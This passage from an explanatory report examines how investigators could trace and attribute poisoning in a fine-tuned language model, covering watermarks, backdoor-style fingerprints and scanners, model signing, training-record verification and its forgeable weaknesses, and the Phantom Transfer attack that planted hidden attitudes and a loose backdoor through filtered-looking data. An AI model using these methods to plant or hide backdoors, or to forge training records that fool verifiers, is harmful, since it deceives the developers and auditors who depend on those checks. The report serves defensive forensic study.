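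Bakshi and colleagues saw a similar split after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on instructions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenStamp still identified every news-like text but only 70% of answers to instructions. A distilled KGW mark was identified in 95% of the news-like texts and 9% of the answers. An examiner looking for Tern's mark in TernBooks should probably prompt the model for news stories instead of bookkeeping answers.

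Watermarks seem to survive later fine-tuning better when the model has seen more marked text during training. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a mark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens, compared with the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 81%, against 48% for the version distilled with the usual amount. It was 91% for a model trained only on marked text from the start. Training a large model in this way would be expensive, and fine-tuning on varied web text still weakened the mark considerably.

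Developers can also make a mark more durable against merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) average the model with its unmarked original in random proportions at every training step, and train the model so that the average carries the mark. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51. After fine-tuning, detection still fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects.

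### What a weak mark can still prove

These rates concern single texts, because the researchers want to know whether a given article or answer came from a marked model. An examiner with the weights can generate as many texts as needed. Suppose the university had put OpenMark into Tern, and the detector now recognises only 17% of TernBooks's texts. Out of 100 texts, about 17 would set off the detector, compared with about one from an unmarked model. If the false-alarm rate is really 1% and the results are independent, an unmarked model would set off 17 or more alarms less than once in a quadrillion such tests.

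The false-alarm rate won't be exactly 1%. Xue and colleagues measured 1.06% on human text, 1.28% on text from the same model without the mark, and 0.82% on text from another model. An unmarked bookkeeping assistant might have a higher rate if its usual output happens to fit the secret rule. The examiner should therefore run the detector on clean controls without the mark, and could also try it with unrelated keys.

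A model can also acquire another model's mark without inheriting its weights. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked student model to imitate a marked teacher's output probabilities, and the student inherited most of the detectable signal. Finding Tern's mark in TernBooks could therefore mean that TernBooks descends from Tern or that it was trained on Tern's outputs. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of starting weights, which needs no inserted mark, could help distinguish the two.

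Marks would be more informative if the university used a different key for each release. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key seldom sets off the detector for another. If the university later discovered that one release of Tern was poisoned, it could use the keys to find models descended from that release. Each would still need testing for the backdoor.

### Fingerprints that look like backdoors

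Some developers identify their models with a secret question and answer. The 2026 paper *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* calls this a backdoor-based fingerprint and defines it as a trigger that makes the model produce specific content. The university might train Tern to answer an odd phrase with "heron seven lantern", then try the phrase on any model it suspects is a copy.

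Like other backdoors, such fingerprints can be durable. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most fingerprints survived both quantization and fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

A scanner cannot identify the developer's purpose. BAIT, which won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI programme, searches for a backdoor's output without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that when the first token of a planted answer is appended to enough ordinary prompts, the model gives the rest of the answer an unusually high probability. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and flags the model as backdoored if one leads to such a high-probability sequence. It could try "heron", find that "seven lantern" follows, and flag a harmless fingerprint. Reese and colleagues don't report a test on fingerprints, so the rate of such false alarms is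 unknown.

The owner of a fingerprint can explain an alarm by disclosing the phrase and the answer. This explanation is more credible if the owner deposited a hash of both before release, because otherwise a publisher caught with a backdoor could call it a fingerprint. A genuine fingerprint doesn't rule out a second trigger in the model. If the fingerprint is already in Tern, subtracting Tern's weights from those of TernBooks should largely remove it from the comparison.

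*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses a statistical signal instead of a fixed reply. The signal remained detectable after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. A scanner that looks for one fixed sequence should be less likely to detect it, though this would need testing.

### Marks that are meant to break

Fragile watermarks protect a model's integrity and are designed to detect any tampering as sensitively as possible (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*).

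One kind of fragile watermark uses inputs on which the model is almost undecided. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023), Yin, Yin and colleagues adjust an image until a classifier gives every class nearly the same probability. With ten classes, each would get about 10%, so a tiny change in the weights can change the top class. The owner stores the images with the expected answers and later queries the model to check that its answers still match. These images revealed parameter changes of about 0.0001. The method in *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) detected fine-tuning within the first pass over the new data.

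Both methods are for classifiers, and they help most when someone can only query a model. An examiner who has the file can detect any change with a hash. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a hash can't show where the change is. The paper describes an earlier scheme that stores check data in the 12 least significant bits of each parameter. That scheme detected all tampering, traced it to a block of parameters, and partly restored the model's performance.

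This would be hard to apply to TernBooks. Many language models store each weight in only 16 bits, and overwriting 12 of those bits would ruin the model. Full fine-tuning would also break the mark in every block, including the check data needed for repair. An examiner who has Tern can find the location and size of each change by subtraction, without the mark.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) also lists semi-fragile marks, which tolerate some kinds of change. A mark that survives rounding but breaks under training could show that someone trained the model after its release, though later training is not in itself a sign of poisoning.

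### Signed models

A signature links a file's hash to the signer. The signer computes the hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing that key. If someone changes even one weight, the check fails.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a library and command-line program for models of any size and format. It accepts ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model's files against the signature and the signer's expected identity. OpenSSF considers this important because the team that trains a model usually isn't the one that deploys it.

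Signing protects against someone substituting an altered model for the original. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, a company edited an open model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google (2023) notes that a model altered like this would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the person who signed it, but adds that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model.

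The freelance developer can sign a poisoned copy of TernBooks, and the signature will be valid. The signature still helps to attribute the poisoning. If the small firm retrains TernBooks and signs its own version, an examiner who has both signed files can test whether the backdoor was already present in the developer's version. A signature in a dated public log also proves that the file existed by that date. The signer may still be innocent, because somebody could have stolen the key or supplied the signer with poisoned data.

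Google (2025) plans to extend signing to datasets and then to tamper-proof metadata, which could speed up investigations of compromised models. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a similar goal. In an Internet-Draft (a proposal that is not yet a standard), Sharif points out that signing model files doesn't cover where the training data came from, and that existing formats for recording lineage have no cryptographic check. Even a signed statement about the data would prove only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

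### What a stored checkpoint adds

With only Tern and TernBooks, the examiner gets P + C, the sum of the changes from poisoning and clean training. A stored copy of the poisoned version, W₁, separates them:

W₁ − W₀ = P and W₂ − W₁ = C.

In the earlier example, one weight ended 0.003 higher. W₁ would show that it first rose by 0.007 and then fell by 0.004. Doing the same subtraction for every weight gives all of P.

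The examiner can then compare W₁ with Tern before any later training, which is how researchers have mostly tested model diffing. The backdoor may also work better in W₁ than in the published model. But P contains the effects of 9,700 harmless examples as well as 300 poisoned ones. More frequent checkpoints would help if the developer had trained on the poisoned examples in one block, but not if they were spread evenly through the run.

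The developer of TernBooks won't volunteer W₁. A chain of checkpoints is therefore most useful when someone else has kept a copy, or when the developer had to commit to the record before anyone suspected a problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the trainer saves the training code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. A verifier holds hashes of the data and snapshots, and can use them later to check that the trainer hasn't swapped either.

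The hashes don't stop a developer from lying about where training started. The developer could call W₁ a "bookkeeping base" and begin the record there, leaving out the poisoning. The chain has to start from a file that somebody else can vouch for, such as the university's signed release of Tern.

### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

A verifier can test a training record by repeating some of the training. Proof-of-learning, which researchers designed to show that someone had done the work of training a model, uses this idea. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the record as a series of entries (W_i, I_i, A_i), where W_i is a checkpoint, I_i identifies the data used to reach it, and A_i holds other information such as the state of the optimiser. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

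Repeating a recorded training run can't produce an identical result, because computer hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier therefore has to allow some error, and someone faking a record can try to stay within that margin. Supporters of this method, called proof-of-learning, first argued that faking a record would take as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that later work disproved this, and concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

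Proof-of-learning was also designed for an easier task than the examiner's. It has to stop someone from claiming credit for a model without paying to train it. Someone hiding a backdoor has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more on a false record.

### Checking which data a model saw

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a protocol in which the trainer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that this account of the training is false. They tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

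For selected segments of the record, the verifier repeats the training. If W_{i−1} and W_i are the reported checkpoints and Ŵ_i is the verifier's own result, the error is

‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖).

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02.

A cheaper test uses the model's memory of recent data. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

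M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint straight after the model had trained on d, and then declined. The verifier can sample 1% of the examples in each segment and check for this peak.

The trainer also fixes the order of the data by hashing every example, hashing the results together with a small random number, and using the outcome as the seed that sets the starting weights and shuffles the data. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different order, so the trainer can't easily find another dataset that would account for the same checkpoints. Excluding the repeated training, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training the model.

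The tests caught several kinds of false record:

| False record | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two separate runs, joined together | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memory peak for the data supposedly used |
| Examples listed but never used | Too few of the listed examples show a memory peak |
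| Extra examples used but not listed | Repeated training ends somewhere else |

The memory test can't find unlisted examples, the ones that matter for poisoning, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Rerunning the training did reveal them when Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more data in the form of code. But the verifier has to rerun the right segment. If one segment in 18 is false and nothing makes it stand out, rerunning three at random finds it one time in six.

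In TernBooks's poisoned run, 3% of the data was poison, written in the same style as the harmless invoices. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect small additions and "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors". Their method also misses small direct edits to the weights. If the verifier accepts errors up to 0.05 and honest repeats differ by 0.02, an edit can add some error and still pass.

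This approach may work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Choi and colleagues sample segments because repeating an entire large run would take too much compute, but an examiner could repeat a developer's whole run of 10,000 examples several times. The examiner could then measure how much the weights vary from hardware noise, and 300 missing examples might change them by more than that. Nobody appears to have tried this on a backdoor. Someone would also have to adapt the memory test, because the peaks seem weaker near the end of training, when the steps get smaller. The fixed data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

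Newer systems are designed to reduce the trust that records require. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), a separate program runs beside the trainer's and produces a record that others can check by hashing, which takes little compute. The design assumes that the trainer controls the training script, data and memory and wants to forge the record. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a trainer prove a model's loss on texts an auditor chooses without revealing the weights. The proof covers the finished checkpoint, not the full training process. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would choose texts without it, so TernBooks would pass.

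### Poison that the data doesn't reveal

If the developer kept a perfect record and handed over all the training data, an examiner could search the 10,000 examples for "amber quarter" and find the unusual approvals. But poisoned data may look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted an attitude in models through ordinary-looking answers that didn't mention the subject of that attitude.

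Researchers asked one language model, the teacher, to answer general requests briefly while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, then had another model judge each remaining answer three times and dropped it if any judgement found a trace of the sentiment. The remaining answers included "59°" for a temperature conversion. The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each model to name its favourites, wording the request 50 different ways. Models trained on answers from the same teacher without the sentiment almost never named the target.

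Subliminal learning usually works only between closely related models, but this attack also worked across model families. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on answers from Gemma-3, with three treatments of the data:

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
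| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even when told the target and how the attack worked, the judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Without that information, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of examples in a clean dataset. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught at most 5.4%. These low rates weren't simply due to bad filters, because the same kinds of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an inserted trigger word.

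Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but it was larger than that for the Stalin target. They also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for all four targets, which an ordinary examiner would not have. Filtering with this classifier cut the Stalin attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini to zero, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently.

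The method can also produce a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues had Gemma-3 rewrite the requests as if it liked Reagan and answer them as if it liked Catholicism, again removing open references to either. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The resulting models favoured Catholicism more often when a prompt mentioned Reagan. General references to the United States also had some effect, and the reverse pairing worked much less well, so this backdoor is looser than one triggered by an exact phrase.

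Questioning the models after training worked better than filtering the data, at least for models without a trigger. A judge that read the models' answers to direct questions found something odd in every test of the pro-Reagan models without a trigger, and in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. It did much worse on the backdoored models. Draganov and colleagues recommend also auditing the model's internals, including by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning.

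These results have limits that matter for TernBooks. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on the share of poison, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clean examples probably counteract a general attitude more than they counteract a rare trigger. The hidden behaviour was a preference, and nobody has shown that the same method could teach a model to skip payment checks. Draganov and colleagues also didn't formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern.

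An examiner with a complete record could still train a fresh copy of Tern on the data. If the copy developed the same behaviour as TernBooks, the data would be the likely cause, even if no single example looked wrong. The examiner would need the whole dataset, including the clean examples, and would have to know which behaviour to look for. To find out who was responsible, the examiner would also need a record of where the examples came from. In *Phantom Transfer*, the clearest evidence of the poisoning was the instruction given to the teacher, which appears nowhere in the training data.
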